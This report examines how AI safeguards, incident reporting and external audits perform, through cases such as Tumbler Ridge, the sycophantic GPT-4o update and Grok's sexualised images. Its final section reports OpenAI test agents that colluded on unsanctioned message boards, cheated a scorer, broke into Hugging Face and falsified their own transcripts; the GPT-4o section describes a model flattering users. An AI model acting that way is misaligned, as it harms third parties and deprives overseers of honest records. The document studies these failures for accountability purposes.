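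*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes adapting this process to AI. It calls for a standard flaw report and agreed rules of conduct for researchers. It also calls for developers to accept reports about many kinds of flaws, including some outside conventional security, and to promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. Finally, it proposes shared infrastructure for sending a report to every company the flaw might affect.

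The last proposal matters because AI models often share weaknesses, as the 2025 agent competition showed. A report sent to only one developer could therefore leave its competitors' users exposed. Existing systems handle this poorly. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which presents a reporting system for AI flaws, notes that the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities includes some machine-learning flaws, but that many kinds have no precedent there. The paper also describes Vultron, Householder's 2022 protocol for tracking each party's progress in a disclosure involving several vendors.

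AI companies have adopted parts of these ideas. OpenAI's 2026 bounty pays for reports of some safety problems as well as security bugs. Anthropic accepts safety reports by email and is drafting a common severity scale with several partners. But each company still runs its own bounty or inbox and decides what qualifies. The severity scale could help companies agree on urgency, but it doesn't give researchers a single place to send reports.

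AI flaws are also harder to confirm than most software bugs, because the same prompt can produce a harmful reply one time and a refusal the next. A developer that tries the prompt once, gets a refusal and closes the report may be dismissing a real problem. A useful report would therefore give the exact model, date, product and settings, along with how many attempts were made and how many produced the flaw. If a flaw appears in 3 of 50 attempts, the developer has about a 73% chance of missing it in five tries, and would need around 50 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

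## Case reports: what was noticed, by whom, and what followed

Published totals rarely explain how a particular failure happened. For a few failures, journalists, police documents and the companies have given enough detail to show which safeguard first detected the problem, which ones missed it, and how long the correction took.

### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in western Canada, and then took her own life. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT about eight months earlier without telling the police, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). The timeline below also draws on The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, and on O'Leary (2026), a letter from an OpenAI vice-president to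 Canada's AI minister.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | Over several days, the user describes scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT |
| June 2025 | An automated system flags the account, and reviewers assess it |
| June 2025 | About a dozen employees discuss the case, and some urge managers to call the police |
| June 2025 | Managers decide against it, and OpenAI bans the account |
| Date unknown | The user has a second account, which OpenAI does not detect |
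| 10 February 2026 | The attack |
| After the attack | OpenAI contacts the police, then finds the second account and shares it with them |
| 24 February 2026 | Canadian ministers question OpenAI about its procedures |
| 26 February 2026 | OpenAI promises further changes |

Content flagging picked up the conversations first, and human review also worked to the extent that some reviewers saw a possible attacker. The process failed at escalation, because managers judged that the conversations did not meet OpenAI's threshold at the time, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". The staff examined the flag closely and argued about it, so automation bias doesn't explain the decision.

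By OpenAI's own account, the rule was at least partly at fault. O'Leary wrote that the company had since relaxed its criteria, so that a user need not state a target, means and time, and that it would refer the same account to the police if it found it today. The letter dates the start of this work to "several months ago", which would put it before the attack, but doesn't give the date the new criteria took effect. If they were in force before the attack, reviewing recently closed cases might have reopened this one in time. Diab reports in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that OpenAI agreed in March 2026 to re-examine old cases.

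The second account was a separate failure. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who came back, but it discovered this account only after the attacker's name became public. The ban therefore removed only the account that reviewers were worried about, and the user could carry on through one they weren't watching.

Nobody can say whether a call to the police would have prevented the killings. Diab, a law professor, points out that the police already knew the attacker well. Officers had made several mental-health calls to her home, doctors had hospitalised her involuntarily more than once, and police had seized guns from the household, which the lawful owner then petitioned to get back. A report from OpenAI might have added little to what the police knew, or it might have prompted someone to act. She had also allegedly simulated a mass shooting on the gaming platform Roblox, so several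 organisations each had some of the information.

Outsiders can't judge how alarming the conversations were. Wilkins (2026) writes in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that the attacker relied heavily on ChatGPT to plan the Tumbler Ridge shooting, but OpenAI says it saw no credible and imminent planning in the account it banned. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports that OpenAI had not given the chat logs to the government or the public when the ministers met with the company.

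### An arrest in Florida

In September 2026, Anthropic decided to call the police about a user. A woman in Florida allegedly told Claude at 05:10 on 26 September that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and at 01:07 the next morning that she had a new gun. IBTimes UK's *Florida Woman Faces Up to 15 Years* (2026) gives these times from the arrest report. In the second message, she also called the situation a "last chance", according to Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026).

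Investigators wrote that Anthropic's systems flagged the messages and, because of their severity, passed them to a human review team, which reported them. Deputies detained the woman at home without incident. Constantin reported that by 30 September she faced a felony charge of making a written threat of a mass shooting or act of terrorism. It took four days to get from the first message to the charge. This account comes from the police, and Tech Times UK noted in early October that Anthropic had not confirmed it.

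Anthropic had an easier decision in the Florida case than OpenAI had in Tumbler Ridge. The Florida user had allegedly named a target and a weapon and hinted at urgency, which might well have met even OpenAI's stricter 2025 rule. As far as anyone has reported, the Tumbler Ridge user only described scenarios. Wilkins compares the two cases and concludes that Anthropic is at least trying to avoid another Tumbler Ridge, but the Florida arrest is weak evidence about how Anthropic would handle an ambiguous case.

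It's also unclear from the public evidence whether the referral prevented anything or was a false alarm. According to the sheriff, the woman later said she used AI like a "diary". She may have been venting or days away from an attack. A conviction wouldn't settle this, since the charge concerns the threat itself.

Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) quotes Tom's Hardware, which checked Anthropic's report on government requests for the second half of 2025. The report listed no emergency requests from the police, but it doesn't count referrals that Anthropic makes on its own initiative. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, describes another referral within six weeks, about a San Francisco user who allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. Brinsa objects that Anthropic has published no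 threshold for either referral. OpenAI has at least given a total of its referrals for one quarter.

### When the queue is too long

Both cases reached a reviewer quickly enough for the company to act, but others may not. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a "tiny group" whose job is to go through millions of ChatGPT messages can't keep up with the disturbing content. One former worker, whom the article calls Sarah, felt that she read people's diaries for a living. OpenAI's own *helping people when they need it most*, from 2025, describes the company's reviewers of threats to others as "a small team".

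A modest shortage of reviewers soon causes long delays. Suppose that 1,200 flagged conversations arrive each day and the team can read 1,000. After 30 days, 6,000 are waiting, and a new one will wait six days if reviewers take them in order. In the Florida case, less than six days passed between the first message and the criminal charge. Reading the highest-scoring conversations first would get the most obvious emergencies reviewed sooner, but the ambiguous conversations, where a person's judgement adds most, would wait even longer.

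A company can shorten the review queue by hiring more reviewers or by raising the classifier's threshold, which lowers recall. OpenAI has promised to periodically reassess the thresholds its systems use for violence. It would be more informative if it also published waiting times, such as the share of high-risk flags that a person reads within an hour. But overload doesn't seem to explain the Tumbler Ridge decision. About a dozen people discussed that account, and a larger team applying the same rule could have made the same decision.

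### Should the law require a call to the police?

After Tumbler Ridge, Canadian ministers threatened to legislate. BetaKit reported that the AI minister, Evan Solomon, said "internal review alone is not sufficient when public safety is at stake". The argument for a legal duty to report is that a company has commercial reasons not to report its customers, and that a private firm shouldn't make the final decision about a risk to strangers. Canadian law already requires doctors to report suspected child abuse and banks to report suspicious transactions.

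The main privacy objection, made by Geist (2026) in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, is that a duty to report at a low threshold would push companies to watch their users more closely and could put innocent people under police investigation. The same principle would extend to email, text messages and stored documents, which also pass through technology companies. Geist, who teaches internet law at the University of Ottawa, thinks people should judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and followed it, because the right answer is easy to see in hindsight.

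Diab also objects on practical grounds that a doctor assessing a threat can draw on a patient's history and may know whether the patient has access to weapons, while an AI company mostly has fragments of text. A company facing penalties for not reporting threats would report anything doubtful, leaving the police to assess it. Users might then stop discussing difficult feelings with a chatbot or anyone else.

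The size of this problem depends on how many harmless users resemble the dangerous one. Suppose reviewers see 1,000 users a year whose messages are as disturbing as those from Tumbler Ridge, and one of them will attack someone. A rule that treats them all alike either misses the attacker or also sends the police to 999 other people. The true ratio is unknown, but OpenAI could estimate it from its records of similar accounts it banned, which would make the disagreement much easier to resolve.

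Supporters of a reporting duty reply that experts could screen cases first. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, accepts that an unexpected police visit can frighten people and escalate into serious harm, but argues that expert screening would keep the police out of most cases that don't need them. It also concedes that a reporting law might not resolve a case like Tumbler Ridge, where the threat wasn't clearly credible and imminent.

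That concedes a lot, because Tumbler Ridge is why most people are discussing such a law. Some commentators propose that companies report to an independent agency with trained threat assessors, much as banks report to a financial intelligence centre. Diab thinks this would reduce overreporting but would still depend on companies scanning everyone's conversations. But OpenAI and Anthropic already do that scanning. The agency's main weakness is that it would have only the same fragments of text as the companies unless it could also consult police or medical records, which would raise harder privacy questions.

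Geist would instead require companies to publish their criteria for escalation and yearly totals of their disclosures to the police. This would take little effort and is compatible with either side's position. It wouldn't have changed the June 2025 decision on its own, but it would have let outside experts criticise the rule before anyone died. Companies could also consult an outside specialist when their own reviewers disagree, since a case isn't easy if some of a dozen employees want to call the police and others don't.

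### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing it three days later. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Such a model can endorse a bad medical decision or encourage a delusion while the user is happy with the response.

OpenAI staff were the first to notice the problem. The company had run A/B tests, which measure how different groups of users respond to different versions. The Decoder reported that users returned more often to a version labelled "HH" internally. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH in what the company calls a "vibe check". The team found that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users with over-the-top language, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did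 when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Staff set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem, but managers released HH anyway.

OpenAI's review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that its standard tests and A/B tests looked good, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI said it went ahead because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", as quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

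According to Khaleej Times, a researcher identified the risk of sycophancy in 2021, and OpenAI had recently listed sycophancy among the behaviours ChatGPT should avoid. Fixed tests usually miss problems their designers didn't anticipate, but in this case OpenAI knew about the risk and hadn't built a test for it.

User feedback also contributed to the problem. People tend to rate agreement highly, and OpenAI's review suggests that adding a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. According to Georgetown Law, OpenAI's head of model behaviour later said that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback.

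Yet users also forced the correction. The update reached everyone by 25 April. Over the following weekend, people shared screenshots of absurd praise, and on 28 April OpenAI started to restore an earlier version. The ratings and the complaints came from the same population but measured different things. Ratings and return visits show whether people liked a reply at that moment and came back, while a screenshot with a sarcastic caption shows that someone has thought about the behaviour and judged it. A company that treats all of these as "user feedback" can miss a warning because positive ratings far outnumber the complaints.

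The quick rollback deserves limited credit, because the update's flattery was crude enough to be funny, so people noticed it and posted about it. The users most at risk were the least likely to complain. A milder version might have lasted for months, and The Decoder notes that the March version OpenAI restored also had sycophancy problems.

In hindsight, the testers' doubts obviously should have stopped the release, but a vibe check has no fixed criteria and no known error rate. If the same testers had doubts about every second model, blocking each one would delay many releases and would probably teach managers to ignore the testers. OpenAI could estimate the error rate by recording the testers' verdict before each release and comparing it with what happened afterwards. It promised to let such judgements block a launch even when the A/B tests look good, and to add tests for sycophancy.

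### Two rounds of trouble with Claude

Anthropic has published two reviews of why Claude had become worse. The first, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025), covered faults in the systems that run the models. The second, from April 2026, covered changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Worse code is a different kind of harm from violence or flattery, but the cases are useful because Anthropic could trace each complaint to a dated change.

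| What went wrong | Began | Main correction |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 |
| Faulty settings put stray characters, such as Thai letters, into English replies | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 |
| A software fault sometimes discarded the most likely next word | 25 August 2025 | 4 to 12 September 2025 |
| Claude Code reasoned less by default, to save time | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 |
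| Claude Code kept deleting its earlier reasoning in some sessions | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 |
| A new instruction to be brief made its code worse | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 |

Users noticed the problems first in both 2025 and 2026. In 2025, Anthropic's tests missed the decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. In 2026, neither the tests nor employees' own use of the product initially reproduced the problems users reported. The fault that deleted Claude's reasoning had also passed human and automated code review.

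A test can miss a fault that annoys thousands of people. The misrouting at first affected about 0.8% of requests to one model. Suppose the model normally answers 80% of a 1,000-question test correctly, and that misrouting spoils half of the correct answers it touches. The score then falls by about 0.3 percentage points. Chance alone moves such a score by more than one point from run to run, so nobody would notice the drop. But in a service that handles millions of requests a day, the same fault would spoil thousands of answers.

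On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made the misrouting much worse, and at the peak it affected 16% of that model's requests. Under the same assumptions, the test score would fall by more than six points, which is easy to see. But a test can detect the drop only if its questions take the same routes as customers' requests. The same kind of mismatch caused most of the large errors in Williams and colleagues' forecasts at OpenAI.

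The harm was also uneven, because once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, that user's later requests tended to go there too. Some people therefore had a consistently bad experience while others saw nothing wrong, and their honest accounts could contradict each other. Complaints can reveal this pattern, which an average over all traffic hides.

Users complain constantly that a chatbot has become worse, even in weeks when nobody has changed it. Anthropic at first had trouble telling real declines from these complaints, and in 2025 three overlapping faults produced different symptoms on different systems. Its privacy rules restrict engineers' access to conversations that users haven't reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce. The longest problem in each round lasted about a month.

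In 2025, Anthropic responded by building more sensitive tests and running them continuously on the live service. The problems of 2026 still reached users, though the new tests may have caught other faults that didn't. The causes were also different, and one of them, the shorter reasoning, was a deliberate trade-off that users disliked. Before adding the instruction to be brief, Anthropic had tested it for weeks without seeing a decline. A broader set of tests, which the company had but didn't run before release, later showed a drop of about 3% for two models.

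Anthropic wrote both reviews about itself and chose what to include. They are still unusually informative, because Anthropic gave start and end dates and admitted what the tests missed. Few companies publish anything comparable about failures that hurt people more seriously.

### Grok's images of real people

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers requests in public on the social network X. In late December 2025, many people began replying to photographs of women by telling Grok to put the women in bikinis or transparent clothes. Grok often complied and publicly posted the edited pictures, some of which showed children.

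The Center for Countering Digital Hate, the group that tested OpenAI's report form, later examined a random sample of 20,000 of Grok's images. It estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in the eleven days from 29 December to 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group didn't examine the prompts, so the total probably includes some images that weren't altered photographs of real people, but even a small fraction of 3 million would mean a very large number of victims.

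The women in the photographs noticed first, along with other users and journalists. Unlike the former manager in the opening example, they could see the output and complain about it. They therefore detected the problem almost immediately, but the images kept appearing for weeks.

On 9 January 2026, X allowed only paying subscribers to request images from Grok in public replies. Critics pointed out that this turned the abuse into a paid service, and people could still make images elsewhere, including in Grok's own app. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend. On 12 January, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation of X. On 14 January, California's attorney general announced another, and X said it would stop Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for paying users. The European Commission opened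 proceedings on 26 January.

The timing suggests that governments influenced X more than user complaints did. X had all the user reports it needed for about two weeks, but it made its broadest change only after two countries had blocked the product and regulators had stepped in. This evidence is circumstantial, since engineers may already have been working on the change. But a better report button would not have helped much, because the company already knew about the problem.

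The obvious time to stop this was before release. Other companies' image tools commonly refused to undress real people, and a red team given this feature would presumably have tried to make it do so within an hour. xAI hasn't published any pre-release test, so outsiders can't tell whether it failed to test for this or tested and released the feature anyway, which would need different remedies.

The correction was also incomplete. When Reuters reporters tried Grok again after the new restrictions, it still produced sexualised images in most of their tests, even when they told it that the person pictured did not consent. It is therefore better to date the end of an incident from the day an independent tester, using the original kind of request, stops getting the harmful result than from the day the company announces a fix.

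### The four cases compared

The table shows each safeguard's part in the four cases, as far as public accounts allow.

| Safeguard | Tumbler Ridge | GPT-4o update | Claude's quality | Grok's images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content flagging | Caught the first account, missed the second | No known role | No known role | Did not prevent the images |
| User reports | No known role | Ratings favoured the update; complaints led to its withdrawal | Noticed first | Noticed first, but did not suffice |
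| Human judgement inside the company | Banned the user, decided against a referral | Noticed first; managers overruled it | Code review missed at least one fault | Not public |
| Regular testing | No known role | Had no test for flattery | Missed the decline | Not public |
| Pressure from outside | Ministers demanded changes | Public ridicule | Public complaints | Regulators and national blocks |
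| Time to correction | Months for the referral rule; too late for the victims | 3 days to begin the rollback | 4 days to about a month | About 3 weeks, and incomplete |

In two of the cases, Tumbler Ridge and GPT-4o, someone inside the company saw the danger before the harm and was overruled. In the Grok case, the company had ample warning while the harm was happening. Only the Claude faults were mainly a problem of detection. In the other three cases, better classifiers and larger test suites would have helped little unless the companies had also changed who could stop a release or make a referral. External audit played no reported part in any of the four, though an auditor who read OpenAI's referral rule in 2025 could at least have questioned it.

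Companies corrected mistakes fastest when they could undo a single change. OpenAI could restore the earlier version of GPT-4o, and Anthropic could delete an instruction. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the company had no earlier version to restore and had to rewrite a rule. Correcting a mistake quickly matters much less when the first failure is irreversible, as it was for the people who died there.

### Which cases become public

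These four cases can show how a safeguard fails, but not how often. They also came to light because something went badly wrong or looked ridiculous. Suppose a company handles 9,900 of 10,000 dangerous cases correctly. If journalists learn of half the failures and one in 200 of the successes, they will have about 50 stories of each kind, and the company's failure rate will appear to be 50% when it is actually 1%.

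Selection can also flatter a company. A police referral has four possible outcomes:

- The company refers a dangerous user. An arrest follows, and court records and news stories make it public.
- The company refers a harmless user. Officers visit, find nothing and leave, and the person probably prefers not to talk about it.
- The company doesn't refer a dangerous user. If there is an attack, everyone hears about it.
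- The company doesn't refer a harmless user, and nothing happens.

The public mostly sees the first and third outcomes. Recall depends on those two, but a few famous cases don't show how often either occurs, and an attack that someone called off leaves no trace. The false positive rate depends on the second and fourth outcomes, which the public almost never sees. Debate after a tragedy therefore tends to favour more referrals, because the people whom a looser referral rule would harm don't appear in the news.

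Companies also influence which cases become known. They can point to plots that a referral disrupted, as OpenAI did, and they are more likely to publish a review of a fault they have fixed than of one they haven't. Incidents on a public network are easier to document than those in private chats, so Grok's images may be better known than equally serious harms that occurred in private.

OpenAI's promised review of its old cases could supply a rate if it were systematic. The company could draw a random sample of accounts it banned for violence but didn't report, have outside threat assessors judge them without being told what happened next, and publish how many the assessors would have referred. Including the Tumbler Ridge account in the sample, unlabelled, would test whether experts can pick it out without hindsight.

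## Evidence on external audits

OpenAI's review of its old cases would be more convincing if an outsider chose the sample and published the result. External audits are meant to provide that kind of check. Because there is little direct evidence that they make AI systems safer, much of the useful evidence comes from factories, hiring software and social media.

### What an audit needs

An auditor first needs criteria specific enough to check, such as whether a trained reviewer reads every high-risk flag within an hour. A claim that the company takes safety seriously is too vague to audit. The auditor also needs access to the evidence and enough independence to report bad news. Someone outside the company has to see the result, and a bad result has to have a consequence, such as a fine, a delayed release or a lost customer.

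Suppose an auditor checks 300 randomly drawn closed cases against OpenAI's written rule on police referrals and finds that the reviewers made no mistakes. By the rule of three, up to 1% of all closed cases could still be wrong, or 500 cases if the company closed 50,000 that year. The audit is still worth having, but only if the auditor chose the 300 cases, because the calculation doesn't apply to cases the company chose.

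Evaluators have similar worries about their own work. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that assessments inside AI companies "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

### Models, procedures and effects

Audits of AI can examine three different things:

| Subject | Typical question | Evidence | What the audit can miss |
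|---|---|---|---|
| A model | Does it refuse to help plan an attack? | Its answers, and sometimes its internal workings | Faults in the product built around it |
| A company's procedures | Did reviewers follow the referral rule? | Records, interviews, internal tests | Harm that occurs when everyone follows the rule |
| A product's effects | Did fewer people come to harm? | Outcomes, complaints, samples of real output | The cause of any change |

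The Tumbler Ridge case shows the limit of auditing whether a company follows its own procedures. According to OpenAI, its managers applied the referral rule in force at the time, so an auditor who checked only for compliance might have passed them.

Independent researchers were able to audit the effects of the hospital sepsis model because they could look up which patients had developed sepsis. There is no comparable record of which chatbot users came to harm.

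Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model misses earlier risks, because a model may do damage inside the company months before its release. That risk depends heavily on whether the company's monitors cover every use and how staff respond to alarms. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research would gain work if companies embedded evaluators as it recommends, but its point about damage before release is hard to dispute, since the worst known incident of 2026 happened during a company's internal testing.

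The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, from the nonprofit evaluator METR, describes a broader kind of audit. METR assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and each company gave it access to its most capable internal models. Examining four companies at the same time makes them easier to compare and makes it more awkward for any one of them to refuse.

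### Why querying a model is not enough

Many outside testers get roughly what a customer gets: they can send the model questions and read its answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that this is too little for a serious audit. They distinguish four main kinds of access:

- With black-box access, the auditor chooses inputs and sees outputs.
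- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gave to possible next words.
- White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), and lets the auditor train it further.
- Outside-the-box access covers the surrounding material, such as training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results.

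They argue first that there are far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. A black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter, and may never find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input sets off. The auditor also can't examine the parts of a system separately. A run of refusals could mean that the company trained the model well, or that a filter is compensating for a badly trained model. The difference matters if someone later misconfigures the filter, as happened with some of OpenAI's biological safeguards.

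Black-box results can also mislead. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. A hiring model might pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while relying on biased reasoning.

White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient. Auditors can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, then follow the changes that lead towards a failure. They can also train the model a little further to see whether it has a hidden dangerous ability. Outside-the-box access lets auditors trace a fault to the training data or see which problems the company already knew about.

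Companies object that this could leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis they like on the company's computers while preventing them from copying the weights. Secure rooms and legal agreements can reduce the risk further, as they do in other industries.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Querying a system gives concrete evidence about it, works on any kind of model, and carries fewer risks than deeper access.

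The two positions are compatible, and some faults can be detected only from outside the model. When Anthropic's servers misrouted requests in 2025, an auditor who studied Claude's weights would have found nothing wrong. Casper and colleagues are more persuasive about rare and deliberately hidden failures, which clean test results are least able to rule out. Three of them worked at Apollo Research, so they too had an interest in wider access. It would take almost no effort to follow their most useful recommendation, that every audit report should state what access the auditor had.

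### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Access doesn't help if the auditor has a reason to lie. The best causal evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many factories must have their pollution audited every year. Factories chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that tested a different system on 473 plants.

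The researchers randomly assigned about half of the plants to the new system, in which the regulator chose each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. The rest stayed under the old system. Engineers revisited some plants soon after the audits and repeated the measurements, a step known as a backcheck. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

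Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), while the backchecks implied that 59% did. Even if every violation they reported was real, the auditors caught only about 12% of the plants that broke the limit. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The same audit firms behaved differently under the two systems, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

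The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters cut theirs the most. This is the most valuable result for comparing safeguards, because the researchers measured harm as well as audit quality.

Simple arithmetic helps explain why the reform worked. A false report is worth making when:

value of pleasing the plant > chance of being caught × cost of being caught

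Random assignment and central payment reduced what an auditor could gain from a false report, because a plant could no longer reward its auditor with more work. Backchecks raised the chance of being caught, and paying auditors for accuracy raised the amount they would lose if caught. The trial tested all these changes together, so it can't show which mattered most.

The lesson about incentives probably applies to AI better than the size of the effect does. An engineer can return to a chimney and measure the same pollutant in the same units, but AI auditors have few agreed measures, and a model may answer the same prompt differently the next day. The regulator in Gujarat could also penalise or close a plant that broke the limits, a threat that voluntary AI audits lack. The plants may have cut their pollution mainly because they feared the regulator would now learn their true emissions.

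### New York City's hiring law

New York City has the longest record with a law requiring AI audits. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that they use the tool.

The main measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate for one group / selection rate for the most-selected group

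If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city's law requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. At most about 5% of these employers had visibly done what the law requires.

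The other 95% may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers largely decide whether theirs qualify. An employer who publishes nothing may have no such tool, may have concluded that its recruiters have the final say, or may be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell which, and Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The law's limited scope also illustrates Green's worry about human oversight, since having a person nominally in charge can exempt a tool from audit.

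Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, but employers with worse results had a reason not to publish them, since the figures could help an applicant sue. The published audits are therefore a poor guide to hiring software in general.

New York's State Comptroller reviewed the law's enforcement in December 2025 and found it ineffective. The city department responsible mostly waited for complaints and received two in two years. Applicants rarely know that software rejected them, so they are in much the same position as the former manager in the opening example. The city's helpline also misrouted most of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools.

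The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. Some of the 17 may be lawful, but a few doubtful cases would not explain so large a gap. The auditors were in effect rechecking the regulator's work, and their check revealed more than complaints had in two years.

The city's experience shows that an audit requirement achieves little when companies decide for themselves whether it applies to them and nobody checks. It isn't evidence that bias audits are useless, because so few employers published one.

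### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act avoids the first of these problems. The European Commission decides which platforms and search engines are large enough to need a yearly audit, and publishes the list. For each legal duty, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. After a negative opinion, the platform has a month to explain how it will act on the auditor's recommendations or why it won't.

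The platform still chooses and pays its auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did. The law limits this conflict of interest somewhat. The fee can't depend on the result, the auditor can't have sold the platform related services in the previous year, and the same firm can't audit a platform for more than ten consecutive years. However, no one repeats the auditor's measurements to check them.

Even so, these auditors do report bad news, as KPMG's count of negative opinions on how platforms answer user reports showed. Gujarat's auditors almost never reported anything so unfavorable under the old system. One likely reason is that auditors can check a platform's logs to see whether it answered a notice. They have much more room to be lenient about whether a platform has done enough to reduce a risk to teenagers' mental health, since the law doesn't define how much is enough.

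Negative audit opinions are evidence that audits detect problems, but not that platforms answer more user notices afterwards. A fair test of that effect would compare the share of notices answered before and after each audit.

ChatGPT's designation means OpenAI must comply with these rules by the start of January 2027. The first platforms covered had to complete an audit within a year of their own compliance deadline. If ChatGPT follows the same timetable, its first audit will be due around the beginning of 2028, and the public may see it some months later.

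An auditor could then settle the question that the Center for Countering Digital Hate raised with its 20 reports. With access to OpenAI's logs, the auditor could draw 1,000 user reports at random and check how many received an answer, how long each answer took and what OpenAI changed as a result. But the designation treats ChatGPT as a search engine, so the audit may not cover everything people do with it.

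### The Hugging Face investigation

AI laboratories have mostly admitted outside investigators voluntarily. The most detailed result so far concerns an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both safety organisations, work at its offices to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found and the terms they worked under.

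OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. Many had received tasks that were impossible by mistake, and they started looking for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating.

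Hundreds of agents then worked together to fool the scorer. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Some also learned to falsify their own records, so a transcript showed a different command from the one the agent had run. METR found this in about 7% of the transcripts, always on a small scale. The agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

The falsified transcripts matter for audits in general, because an auditor who relies on logs has to assume they are accurate. The tampering in this case was crude and easy to notice, but a more careful agent could have left a record that looked normal.

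METR had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. After METR raised questions in its first report about how OpenAI had compiled the data, the company invited the team back for two more visits, bringing the total to six days, and supplied a more complete set of about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI deserves credit for this, but a less cooperative company could have stopped after the first visit, leaving a weaker report that would still have been described as independent.

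Three people couldn't read that much material in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which METR says are often unreliable. The agents were mostly copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a small part in the attack. One analysis agent failed to make clear that another agent's behaviour had been malicious and deceptive. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reports that the investigators themselves warned that relying on these agents could weaken their findings. The problem of shared mistakes arises here too, so using another company's model for part of the analysis would have been a sensible precaution.

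OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the Redwood researcher on the team, says the agreement excluded how well the safeguards worked, how far the break-in went, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were adequate. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but both fell outside the agreed scope. The team also couldn't query the unreleased model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down.

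The report therefore explains the agents' actions much better than it explains why nobody stopped them. The latter matters more for judging a company's safeguards, but explaining it would have required an audit of procedures. OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as the outsiders' 91-page report, as Fortune (2026) reported. METR did not see OpenAI's account in advance and had no mandate to check it.

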